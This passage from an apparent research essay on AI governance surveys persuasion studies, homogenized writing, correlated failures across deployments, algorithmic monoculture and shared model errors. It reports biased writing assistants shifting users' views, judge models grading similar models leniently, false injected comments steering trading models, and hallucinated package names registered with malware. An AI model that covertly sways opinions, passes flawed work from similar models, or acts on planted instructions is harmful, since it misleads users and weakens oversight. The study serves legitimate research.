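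All these models were instructed to persuade, which most chatbots are not. So the results are better evidence of what a campaign could achieve with a cheap model than of what happens when millions of people ask an ordinary chatbot about politics.

### Writing and opinions that become more alike

AI assistance can also make people's work more similar, even when it improves each piece. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes a preregistered experiment in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

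Readers rated the stories from the five-idea group 8.1% higher for novelty than those from people working alone, and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included how publishable they seemed. The less creative writers gained most. To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser converted each story into a list of numbers representing its content and compared it with the average of the other stories in its group. Access to one idea brought stories closer to that average by 10.7% of the full range found among people working alone, and access to five ideas by 8.9%.

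Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves the group worse off. A reviewer who read the stories one at a time would have concluded that AI made them better. The loss of variety was modest, though, and each writer wrote only one very short story. GPT-4 was a frontier model at the time, so the result does not show what a small model would do.

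Later studies suggest that the effect depends on what researchers measure and how people use the model. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compared 6,875 essays and found that AI improved quality and made some features more uniform but others more varied, including the range of perspectives. With more specific instructions, the same model increased variety in depth of argument instead of reducing it. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that Sourati and colleagues studied 880,000 texts and found that AI made writing more uniform and less complex but left the core content unchanged.

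Similarity matters more when the model pulls everyone in a particular direction. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote about subjects such as food and festivals, some with autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. The suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans, even about their own festivals. Only 36 Indians wrote with AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

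Suggestions can influence opinions as well as style. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about contested issues with a deliberately biased assistant. The participants' views moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not notice, according to The Transmitter. Science News notes that if large numbers of people used the same biased model, it could sway the views of a whole population. How much ordinary assistants shift opinions depends on how biased they are, which the experiments did not measure.

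### Whether small harms become irreversible

Many small harms can add up to a large total without threatening society as a whole. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. A "decisive" catastrophe results from a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the resources people depend on. In an "accumulative" catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

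She illustrates accumulative risk with an imagined world in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have eroded trust, automation has destabilised the economy, and surveillance has discouraged dissent. Cyberattacks then cut power on three continents, markets crash, and governments can no longer cooperate well enough to recover. Each problem makes the others harder to solve, so together they do more damage than they would separately.

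The scenario does not show that small harms alone could bring down a society. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock could do so if the society is already fragile, but the shock in her example is a coordinated attack against power grids on several continents. Such an attack would be a disaster even for a healthy society, and it is the kind of danger frontier laws target. The example better supports the idea that accumulated harms could make a severe crisis permanent.

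For small harms to build up, they must also persist rather than be repaired quickly. Kasirzadeh compares them to greenhouse gases, which build up because they stay in the atmosphere. But if a company wrongly refuses a refund and corrects the mistake a week later, the refusal adds to the year's total of harms without leaving society any weaker.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o on people's opinions remained after a month. Suppose a person had a conversation every month that moved their opinion by 10 points, and 40% of each shift remained a month later. If the shifts kept fading at that rate, the total would level off at about 17 points. If the remaining 40% never faded, the total would pass 50 points within a year, unless later conversations had less effect. The researchers followed up only once, so their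 data cannot show which case is closer to the truth.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected and cites the global disruption caused by COVID-19. But most societies recovered from the worst of it, so the example is better evidence of how fast a crisis can spread than of permanent collapse. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom she quotes, counts only a single decisive event as an existential catastrophe. That is partly a matter of definition, since a gradual decline could still end in a decisive moment. In a report, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre also doubts that wide reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe.

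The evidence for accumulative existential risk is therefore weak, although damage could become permanent if people gradually lost the ability to take back decisions they had delegated to AI. But harms can be irreversible for individuals without threatening civilisation. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) describes how the Dutch tax agency used a simple algorithm, which needed very little computing power, to flag possible benefits fraud. The algorithm discriminated against minorities and low-income families, and the consequences included unjust debts, separated families and suicides.

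### Benefits and alternatives

Benefits add up across millions of uses just as harms do. If the popular model in the earlier example saved 1,000 people from harm each year while harming 100, withdrawing it would be a mistake. Persuasion can be useful too. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* lists public information and education among the possible uses of persuasion. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites preliminary evidence that hearing opposing views from a chatbot can reduce hostility towards other groups.

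But harms that a developer could cheaply prevent are not acceptable just because the benefits outweigh them. The benefits and harms may also fall on different people. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers got better stories while readers as a group got less variety, so no individual writer had a reason to stop using the model.

A fair estimate must also account for what people would otherwise have used. Suppose a small medical chatbot gives harmful advice once in 10,000 questions, but the web searches it replaces mislead people once in 5,000. Over 100 million questions, the chatbot would cause 10,000 harms and prevent 20,000. Older technologies can also influence opinion. In one experiment from *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, biased search results raised the number of participants who chose the favoured view from 135 to 159, an increase of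 17.8%.

This objection greatly weakens any estimate that treats all of a chatbot's influence as new. It is weaker where AI does worse than the alternative, as it seems to when it flatters users more than other people would. It is also weaker where cheap models create uses that would not otherwise exist. A campaign that could never pay canvassers to hold a million conversations with voters might be able to afford them with an 8-billion-parameter model, and most of those voters would otherwise have had no conversation at all.

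### Severity and regulators' priorities

Regulators may have good reason to start with frontier models even if everyday harms are greater in expectation. They can learn from everyday harms as they occur and order a developer to fix its model, but after a large enough catastrophe they may have no chance to correct the mistake. They might therefore give extra weight to preventing the worst outcomes.

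Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, argue that this gets the priorities wrong. They compare experienced drivers driving large pickup trucks through a city at 10 miles an hour with inexperienced teenagers in small cars going 90. The small cars are more dangerous because of how people drive them. Similarly, they argue, a small model in a sensitive setting may do more harm than a large one that never leaves a laboratory.

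The comparison works well for everyday harms but less well for catastrophes, because a pickup truck can do only somewhat more damage in a crash than a small car. If a frontier model could help someone start a pandemic, it could do far more harm than a small model, even if most people used it carefully. Frazier and Reddie accept that compute thresholds could still trigger closer scrutiny of a model's training data and intended uses.

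The severity argument is strongest as a reason to examine frontier models first. It does not justify ignoring other models, because the value of each extra hour of a regulator's time depends on how much harm it would prevent. In the earlier example, halving the popular model's error rate would prevent 50 expected harms a year. Halving the specialist model's 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe would also prevent 50. But halving that chance would prevent only 5 if it were actually ten times lower, and 500 if it were ten times higher.

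## Correlated failure across separate deployments

Reducing a model's error rate lowers the expected number of failures per year. Whether those failures happen a few at a time or all together depends on how strongly failures are correlated across separate deployments. A deployment here means one organisation's use of a model in a product or decision process.

### How correlation changes the number of failures

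Suppose 10,000 companies each run an AI system with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any given year. The expected number of failures is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 per year, and correlation affects only how much the yearly total varies around that average.

To see by how much, count each deployment as 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. With a failure probability of p, this count has a variance of p(1−p), or 0.0099 here. The variance of the total is the sum of these N variances plus a covariance for each deployment paired with each of the others. There are N(N−1) of these covariances, and if every pair has the same correlation ρ, each one equals ρp(1−p). Adding everything up gives:

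variance of the number of failures = N p(1−p) [1 + (N−1)ρ]

If the failures are independent, ρ is zero, the variance is 99, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 10. If ρ is 0.1, the bracket is about 1,001 and the standard deviation rises to about 315.

With a correlation of 0.1, when one deployment fails, the chance that any other given deployment also fails that year is 10.9% instead of 1%. Even a correlation of 0.001 would more than triple the standard deviation of the yearly number of failures, to 33, compared with independent failures. The effect is this large because 10,000 deployments form about 50 million pairs, and the correlation within each pair adds to the variance.

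The number of failures cannot fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 315 around a mean of 100 implies many quiet years and a few very bad ones. The formula does not determine how bad those years are. In one pattern that fits, about ten years in eleven have no failures and the eleventh has about 1,090. In another, nearly every year has about 90 failures, but roughly once in a thousand years all 10,000 systems fail. Both patterns have a mean of 100 and a correlation of 0.1. An insurer would want to know which pattern it faced, but could not tell from the correlation alone.

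The same reasoning applies to averages. The price of a share, for example, reflects the combined judgement of many traders, and their separate mistakes partly cancel out. If each trader's mistake has variance σ² and each pair of mistakes has correlation ρ, then:

variance of the average mistake = (1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As the number of traders, N, grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second term, ρσ², stays the same, so the variance cannot fall below it. With ten thousand independent traders, the standard deviation of the average mistake would be 1% of a single trader's. With a correlation of 0.1, it could never fall below about 32%, and it would already be close to that level with a hundred traders.

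### When a more accurate algorithm leaves both firms worse off

Correlation can also lower the quality of decisions even when no shock occurs. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for competing firms that choose staff with the same algorithm. "Algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region that grows only one crop.

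A simplified example with invented numbers shows how. Two firms each want to hire one person from a large pool. One outstanding candidate would earn a firm $100,000 more than anyone else. The firms choose in random order, and the second cannot hire the person the first has chosen. Each firm's own recruiters recognise the outstanding candidate 60% of the time, and the two firms' recruiters make mistakes independently. Both firms could instead buy an algorithm that recognises the candidate 80% of the time but gives them the same ranking. Any method that fails to recognise the candidate ranks them near the bottom.

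The table shows how much extra profit a firm can expect, depending on what it and its competitor use.

| | Competitor uses recruiters | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | $42,000 | $36,000 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $56,000 | $40,000 |

A firm earns more with the algorithm whatever its competitor does, so both firms buy it. Each can then expect $40,000, less than the $42,000 it could expect if neither did. Two independent sets of recruiters give the outstanding candidate two chances, and at least one set succeeds 84% of the time. The shared algorithm is better than either set of recruiters, but it gives the candidate only one chance, at 80%.

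Kleinberg and Raghavan proved a general version for two firms with one opening each, under two conditions. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better, on average, than the second candidate on the same list. The firm that chooses second then does better with an independent ranking than with the next name on its competitor's list. The second condition is that a firm gains when the competitor choosing ahead of it is less accurate, because that leaves better candidates behind. If both conditions hold, for any level of human accuracy there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt, even though both would be better off if neither did. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

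The theorem shows only that some such algorithm exists. In the invented example, the loss occurs only if the algorithm recognises the candidate between 75% and 84% of the time. Below 75%, a firm whose competitor used the algorithm would keep its recruiters, and above 84%, both firms would gain by switching. A shared algorithm therefore does no harm of this kind if it is far better than the people it replaces.

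The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are mostly small. In one with three candidates, the two firms together lost about 4%. In another with three firms, the expected value of each firm's hire fell from about 0.552 to 0.551. In theory, losses can be larger and can even make profitable hiring unprofitable. But under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and with 15 candidates and certain kinds of error, a firm does better by copying its competitor's ranking. The theorem therefore shows that a monoculture can hurt firms, but not how often or how badly.

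### Why applicants may gain on average

Applicants worry instead that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out of every job, a concern that *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) argues is only partly right. In the paper's model, each applicant has a true value to employers, but firms see only an estimate of it, with some error. Under monoculture, all firms use the same estimate. Otherwise, each firm makes its own, with independent errors. Firms make offers to applicants who score above a minimum, which adjusts until every job is filled. Applicants accept the offer they like best.

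Firms fill every job in both cases, so the same number of applicants end up without one, but monoculture changes which applicants those are and which jobs the others get. Under monoculture, an applicant who clears the minimum at one firm clears it at all of them, so everyone who finds a job gets their first choice. With independent estimates, an applicant may get only one offer, from a firm far down their list that happened to overrate them. Applicants therefore do better on average under monoculture.

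Firms do worse under monoculture, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem, and the effect grows with the number of firms. When 25 firms judge independently, a strong applicant has 25 chances to score well. Weaker applicants have 25 chances too, but as long as very large errors are rare enough, the strong applicant's highest score will almost always beat theirs. The market as a whole therefore picks the best applicants, even though each firm's judgement is poor. When the firms share one algorithm, a strong applicant whom it underrates is underrated by every firm.

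Applicants who can afford only a few applications may also prefer monoculture, because applicants who send more gain no advantage when every firm sees the same score. Peng and Garg cite American college admissions, where students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

These results depend heavily on the fixed number of jobs. Banks don't have to make a fixed number of loans, so if they all adopted one algorithm that underrated the same borrowers, total rejections could rise. Peng and Garg also leave aside whether a shared algorithm could spread one racial or social bias across a market. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) notes that their model describes the final matching without specifying how firms and applicants reach it. In that paper's model, firms decide simultaneously whom to interview and then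 make offers to everyone who passes. If firms with identical rankings all approach the same few people at once, most firms will have to try again before the market settles.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

The theory compares one shared algorithm with fully independent judgement. Real markets fall in between, since companies can choose among many language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how different those models are. Their largest dataset, from a Hugging Face leaderboard, contained the answers of 349 open models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

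When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on average. Most questions had ten options, so models choosing at random among the wrong answers would have agreed 12.7% of the time. Every pair agreed more often than that. On a second leaderboard, with 71 open and closed models and three wrong options per question, the average was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

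Kim and colleagues then examined which kinds of model pairs agreed most on their shared errors. Other things being equal, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two models with the same architecture. Models of similar size also agreed more. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement was higher by about 5 points on the first leaderboard and about 14 points on the second. So two accurate models can make many of the same errors even if they come from different companies and have different architectures.

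The architecture effect probably reflects shared base models as well as design. Many of the 349 models are modified copies of Qwen, Llama or Gemma models, so two with the same architecture often have the same base model and may have inherited its flaws.

The comparison with chance also exaggerates how alike the models are. Exam writers include plausible wrong answers, so even two students who had never met would choose the same ones more often than chance predicts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and that accurate models may choose those more often. Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect, because good models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. Part of the link between accuracy and similarity may therefore come from the tests.

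Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Simple agreement is misleading because accurate models agree whenever they are both right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for a total of 82%. Goel and colleagues therefore measured how much agreement exceeds the level expected from accuracy alone:

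similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means two models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. The measure treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty explains little of the trend.

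This is weaker confirmation than it looks because both studies drew on the same Hugging Face leaderboard. They also measured something narrower than the ρ in the variance formula. The 42% figure is how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It leaves out how often both are wrong on the same question, so it does not mean a correlation of 0.42.

Kim and colleagues did measure a correlation in a third dataset. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated a sample of the same pairs by hand. They defined a model's error as the difference between its rating and the human one. The errors of two average models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure is probably too high as well, because the researchers subtracted the same human rating from both models' ratings, so any human misjudgement appears in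 both errors.

### Hiring with twenty language models

Kim and colleagues used these ratings to simulate a job market. Up to 20 firms each received the same résumés for the same job description, ranked them with a language model, and interviewed the top quarter. Each firm picked its model at random.

If the 20 firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, each applicant would have had a 75% chance of rejection at each firm and about a 0.3% chance (0.75^20) of rejection by all of them. In the simulation, where the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Six firms choosing independently would have rejected about 18% of applicants at every firm, so by this measure the 20 firms offered roughly as many separate chances as six independent ones. If all 20 had used a single model, the same quarter of applicants would have gotten every interview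 and the other 75% would have gotten none.

The simulation cannot show how many of the 20% the models treated unfairly. Twenty perfect recruiters would all interview the same best-suited quarter of applicants and shut out the other 75%. The 0.3% figure describes firms that choose at random, which nobody would want. A high rate of exclusion is a problem only to the extent that the models agree on the wrong people. Kim and colleagues also say that some exclusion may be acceptable if some résumés fit the job badly.

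They therefore ran a second simulation, closer to Peng and Garg's theory, in which 30 firms competed to hire one person each from 60 applicants. As the theory predicts, applicants who found jobs tended to get them at firms they preferred more when all firms used the same model. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job when firms shared a model, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

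The results for firms were mixed. Among the markets that used language models, the applicants humans rated highest were least likely to get a job in the one where all firms used a single randomly chosen model. But firms did best when each used some company's latest model, even though these models were more alike than a random selection, because the extra accuracy mattered more to them than the extra variety. This fits the invented example above, where a shared algorithm does no harm once it is good enough.

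The simulation used only 60 résumés, and the human ratings used as ground truth covered only 30 of them. The models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 or earlier. In real hiring, a recruiter might overrule the model, and the firms would not all be advertising the same job.

### Models that check other models

Companies increasingly use one model to check the work of another, because people are too slow and expensive to read everything. The protection this gives depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and a second model misses 10% of them, so ten get through. If the second model instead shares the misconceptions behind half of the errors and misses all of those, at least 50 get through, even if it did as well as other checkers when tested on the work of unrelated models.

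Goel and colleagues tested whether models grade similar models more leniently. Nine models judged, from their own knowledge, whether 39 models' written answers to difficult questions were correct. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers as correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

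The pattern held for all nine judges and extended beyond models from the same family. After adjusting for each model's accuracy, the correlation between a judge's score for a model and its similarity to that model ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and was generally higher for the smaller judges. Kim and colleagues likewise found that judges overestimated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

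Neither study shows what would happen if a judge became less similar to the model it was checking but stayed equally accurate, which is what someone choosing a judge would most like to know. Goel and colleagues note that nobody yet has a good way to make a model less similar to others without making it worse.

### Markets that run on shared information

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a financial market to find out whether shared errors add up to systemic risk in the financial sense. Each trade in a market moves the price that everyone else sees, whereas one model's answer on a multiple-choice test does not affect another's next question.

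The researchers first had seven language models each respond to 64 trading scenarios that varied in the gap between price and true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They estimated how strongly each model reacted to the price gap and set that part of its behaviour aside. They then calculated how closely what remained matched for each of the 21 pairs of models.

Pairs of more capable models were more correlated, whether the researchers measured capability by an exam of general knowledge and reasoning or by people's votes on chatbot answers. The remainders had a variance of 0.021 for a single model and 0.010 for the average of a very large group. Adding more models could therefore remove only about half of the variance, which implies an average correlation of nearly 0.5. Sharing a provider had no significant effect, and Ross and colleagues conclude that buying from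 several companies does not address the main cause of the problem.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations, and standard significance tests overstate the certainty of the result. One weak model with erratic answers could account for much of the trend. Ross and colleagues say their data came from eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven would include only three pairs with a shared provider. That is too few to show that the provider makes no difference, and Kim and colleagues found an effect with tens of thousands of pairs.

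The second experiment put models into a market for a single asset. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90, while other traders bought and sold at random. The researchers measured the tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value. Replacing more of the random traders with language models reduced this error. The models had approximate information about the asset's value and traded on it, so their similarity did no harm on this measure.

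In the third experiment, every model received eight comments in each round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower figure. This reversed the result. When language models did all the trading, the tracking error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. With neutral comments, all of the models' trades had moved the price towards the true value. With the false comments, only 68% of the Gemini model's trades did so, along with 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 42% of those made by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three.

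This experiment provides more evidence about shared information than about shared models. Each simulated market contained only one family of models, so it could not show whether a mixture would have been safer, and the false comments fooled all three families. The researchers also told the models directly what to believe, gave them no reliable source to check it against, and ran each version only three times. The effect could be weaker in real markets, where traders have different information and a strong incentive to profit from others' mistakes. It could also be stronger, because real markets have linked assets and investors who must sell when prices fall.

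The experiment shows how quickly a correlation can change. The same models that corrected prices in one version distorted them in another, and only the comments were different. A regulator who measured the correlation between models in normal conditions might badly underestimate how correlated they would be on a day when they all read the same false report.

### Correlation above and below the thresholds

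The evidence on shared errors gives some support to the second premise of the argument against relying on thresholds alone, that much of the reach and sharing lies below them. Most of the 349 open models that Kim and colleagues compared have fewer than 35 billion parameters. Even if it were trained on the 36 trillion tokens assumed earlier for the Qwen models, a model of that size would have used about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Models can clearly share errors, then, without being at the frontier. However, the researchers started from the 500 most accurate models on the leaderboard, so their sample probably leaves out the very small models that are downloaded most.

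All three studies found that models become more similar as they become more capable, so this evidence is not a reason to single out small models. If so, two frontier models from rival companies may have more in common than two small ones, and a regulator concerned only with correlation might start with the models the thresholds already cover.

But correlation doesn't measure how often failures happen, and more capable models usually make fewer errors. Suppose 10,000 deployments of weak models each have a 5% chance of failure in a year, with a correlation of 0.1. Another 10,000 deployments use strong models with a 1% chance of failure and a correlation of 0.3. The expected number of failures is 500 in the weak group, with a standard deviation of about 690, and 100 in the strong group, with a standard deviation of about 545. The strong group's yearly total varies less even though its failures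 are three times as correlated. Their correlation would have to reach about 0.48 for the total to vary as much. However, the strong group's bad years would be far worse relative to its normal ones, so people who rely on it might be less prepared.

The number of deployments also matters more when failures are correlated. Having a hundred times as many deployments multiplies the standard deviation of total failures by ten if failures are independent, but by nearly a hundred once correlation accounts for most of the variance. A model with moderately correlated failures in a million products could therefore cause much larger swings in total failures than a model with highly correlated failures in a thousand, and this difference could not be inferred from the models' training compute.

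None of these studies measured the correlation between failures of real products. Leaderboards test every model on the same questions, while a bank's chatbot and a hospital's note-taking system receive different questions and instructions even when they run on the same model. That should make their failures less correlated than the test results suggest. The résumé ratings are closer to real use, because employers who screen applicants for similar jobs give their models much the same task.

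## What models built on the same base inherit

Products from different companies often make the same mistakes because the companies built them from the same parts. Some companies send their users' questions to the same hosted model, some download the same base model and adapt it, and some train their own models on much the same data. A fault can spread in any of these ways, and which one largely determines whether anyone can correct it everywhere.

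### How one fault reaches many products

If a thousand products rely on one model hosted only by its developer, a faulty update reaches all of them at once, and so does the repair. The companies behind the products may not notice either change. Churilov ran into this problem in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of how often models invent the names of software. In April 2026 he tested what DeepSeek offered as its V3.2 model, but the service's responses from the same period carried the name of a newer model. The model may have changed during his tests or shortly afterwards.

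A company that downloads a base model gets its own copy, including any faults. The original developer can publish a corrected version, but this doesn't fix copies people already have. A fault can also pass from one adapted model to the next. According to the National Law Review, Singapore's flagship model, SEA-LION, moved to a base of Alibaba's Qwen3, and developers in the United Arab Emirates built their K2 Think reasoning model on Qwen. A hospital that adapted SEA-LION could inherit a flaw from Qwen3 without having chosen an Alibaba model.

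Two models can share a fault even if they have no parameters in common. If their developers trained them on the same web pages, both may have learned the same falsehood, and correcting one model does not correct the other. Small models trained on the same teacher model's answers can also share its mistakes. The teacher's developer might fix the teacher within days, but students that have finished training keep the mistakes. To remove the fault everywhere, each developer would have to find it and then retrain or adjust its own model.

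### Testing whether shared components cause shared failures

It seems obvious that shared parts would produce shared failures, but the experimental evidence is mixed. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, gave the first mathematical measure of "outcome homogenization", the extent to which the same people get bad results from every system they deal with:

homogenization = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

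If two systems each fail 10% of people and their failures are unrelated, the failures will overlap on about 1% of people, which gives a score of 1. If they overlap on 3%, the score is 3. But scores are hard to compare between systems of different accuracy. With a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier examples, two systems would score 1.9 if each failed 10% of people but 10.9 if each failed 1%.

Bommasani and colleagues first tested the effect of shared training data. They trained simple models on several tasks, such as predicting from US census records whether someone had a job or health insurance. In one version, all the models learned from the records of the same people. In the other, each model learned from the records of different people, drawn at random from the same dataset. The models that shared records were generally wrong about the same people more often. Error rates in the two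 versions were almost identical, so a company that checked only its own model's accuracy would have seen no difference.

The pattern had exceptions. The two versions also converged as the datasets grew, because large random samples from the same source are similar anyway. Failures coincided more for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compared only groups could miss people whom every model failed.

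Researchers trained models to detect whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Some models started from CLIP, a base model trained on a large collection of images and text, and others were trained from scratch, starting from random parameters. The researchers expected the models built on CLIP to make errors on more of the same people, but the models trained from scratch had the most errors in common. This may be because these models were trained only on the celebrity photographs and all learned the quirks of that dataset.

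How the researchers adapted the base model also affected how often failures coincided. Failures coincided more when they left CLIP unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it than when they fine-tuned the whole model. They found the same with RoBERTa, an early language model, on tasks such as sorting news articles and detecting hate speech. But failures coincided about as often with a method that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged as with full fine-tuning, so the number of parameters two models share is a poor guide to how many failures they share. The language experiment included no models trained from scratch, so its results don't show whether sharing a base model made failures coincide more or less.

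The photograph experiment suggests that companies' models might fail together more often if the companies all trained small models on the same public dataset than if they built on a common base. Large language models may behave differently. In the 2025 comparison by Kim and colleagues, models with the same architecture, many of which probably share a base, agreed more often on wrong answers.

### Shared failures in commercial services

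Those experiments used models that the researchers built themselves. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) covers nine services that companies such as Google, Amazon and Baidu offered between 2020 and 2022. Three services judged whether a text was positive or negative, three recognised emotions in faces, and three recognised spoken commands.

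On all 11 test datasets, the three services for a task failed on the same cases more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On one set of voice recordings, their error rates were 22%, 26% and 47%. If those failures had been independent, all three services would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings. They all failed on 12.9%, which gives a homogenization score of nearly 5.

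When a service became more accurate, it rarely corrected the mistakes it shared with both of its competitors. These made up 27% of the mistakes it could have corrected but only 10% of those it did correct. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's service for judging texts became more accurate on a Chinese dataset. It corrected 78 cases that all three services had got wrong, but it also began to fail on 78 others that its two competitors already got wrong. Because Amazon controlled the service centrally, both the corrections and the new mistakes reached every customer at once.

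Toups and colleagues could not test whether shared components caused the overlap in failures, because the companies disclosed too little about their systems. The services may also have failed together because some cases are harder than others. They failed together more often on faces whose expressions human reviewers disagreed about, but also on some that reviewers found clear. Difficulty alone would explain the results only if about a quarter of all cases were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average.

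People can make the same mistakes as each other too. On 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists made the same errors more often, relative to chance, than two AI models did. But for the darkest skin, both models failed on the same images 8.2 percentage points more often than chance would predict, while for the lightest skin they did so slightly less often than chance. The dermatologists' shared errors did not differ significantly by skin tone. Replacing doctors with such models might therefore reduce shared errors overall but concentrate the remaining ones on patients with dark skin.

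### Invented software packages

Programmers build most software from existing packages, which they install from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Usually the installation fails, but if someone has published malicious software under the invented name, a programmer who trusts the model may install it.

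Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. Of the 2.23 million packages the models recommended, 19.7% did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open models, most of which had 34 billion parameters or fewer.

The false names often recurred. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and repeated each one ten times. In 43% of cases the model gave the same false name all ten times, and in 39% it never repeated the name. A developer can look for and correct an error that recurs every time, but a recurring false name may also reach enough users to be worth exploiting.

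Different models seemed to invent different names. Of the distinct false names, 81% each came from only one model, even though the test included several models from the same families, which presumably shared training data. This suggests that shared training data does little to make models repeat each other's errors. But the 81% figure counts each name once, even if a model produced it hundreds of times.

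Churilov gave the same prompts to five models from 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the software packages mentioned did not exist. All five models invented the same 104 names. These were under 5% of the 2,282 distinct false names, but they made up 42% of all false names given, counting repeats. Most false names therefore appear in only a few models, but the ones programmers see most often can be shared by models from four companies.

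Churilov suggests that the models learned these names from the same tutorials and documentation, or that they apply the same naming conventions too widely, but he could not establish which. Anthropic's two models shared only 18% of their combined false names, whereas DeepSeek's and OpenAI's shared 34%, so buying from different companies would not reliably avoid the overlap. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, who corrected it substantially in November 2026 after finding that earlier versions had counted some real packages as false.

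DeepSeek V3.2 invented 4.8% of the packages it named, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V3.2 was trained with less than half the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Much smaller models do worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found lower rates in the larger models of three families. The rate fell from 47.9% to 27.6% for Qwen, from 38.2% to 18.4% for Google's Gemma, and from 39.2% to 20.9% for DeepSeek. Rates from different studies are hard to compare because prompts and counting rules differ. Spracklen and colleagues, for example, had measured 13.6% for a DeepSeek model with about a billion parameters.

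These figures measure how often models expose programmers to a risk, and actual harm may be far rarer. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of Churilov's 2,282 false names. At least one of those packages contained malware, but researchers and defenders also reserve such names. Churilov did not measure how many programmers installed any of the packages.

The registries can also make the models' bad package suggestions much less dangerous for users of every model at once, without any change to the models. When Churilov sent PyPI an earlier list of more than 100 Python package names that all five models had invented, its security team replied that existing rules already blocked all but 41. The models he tested also suggested at least 23 packages that had once contained malware but that the registries had since removed.

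### Corrupted training data

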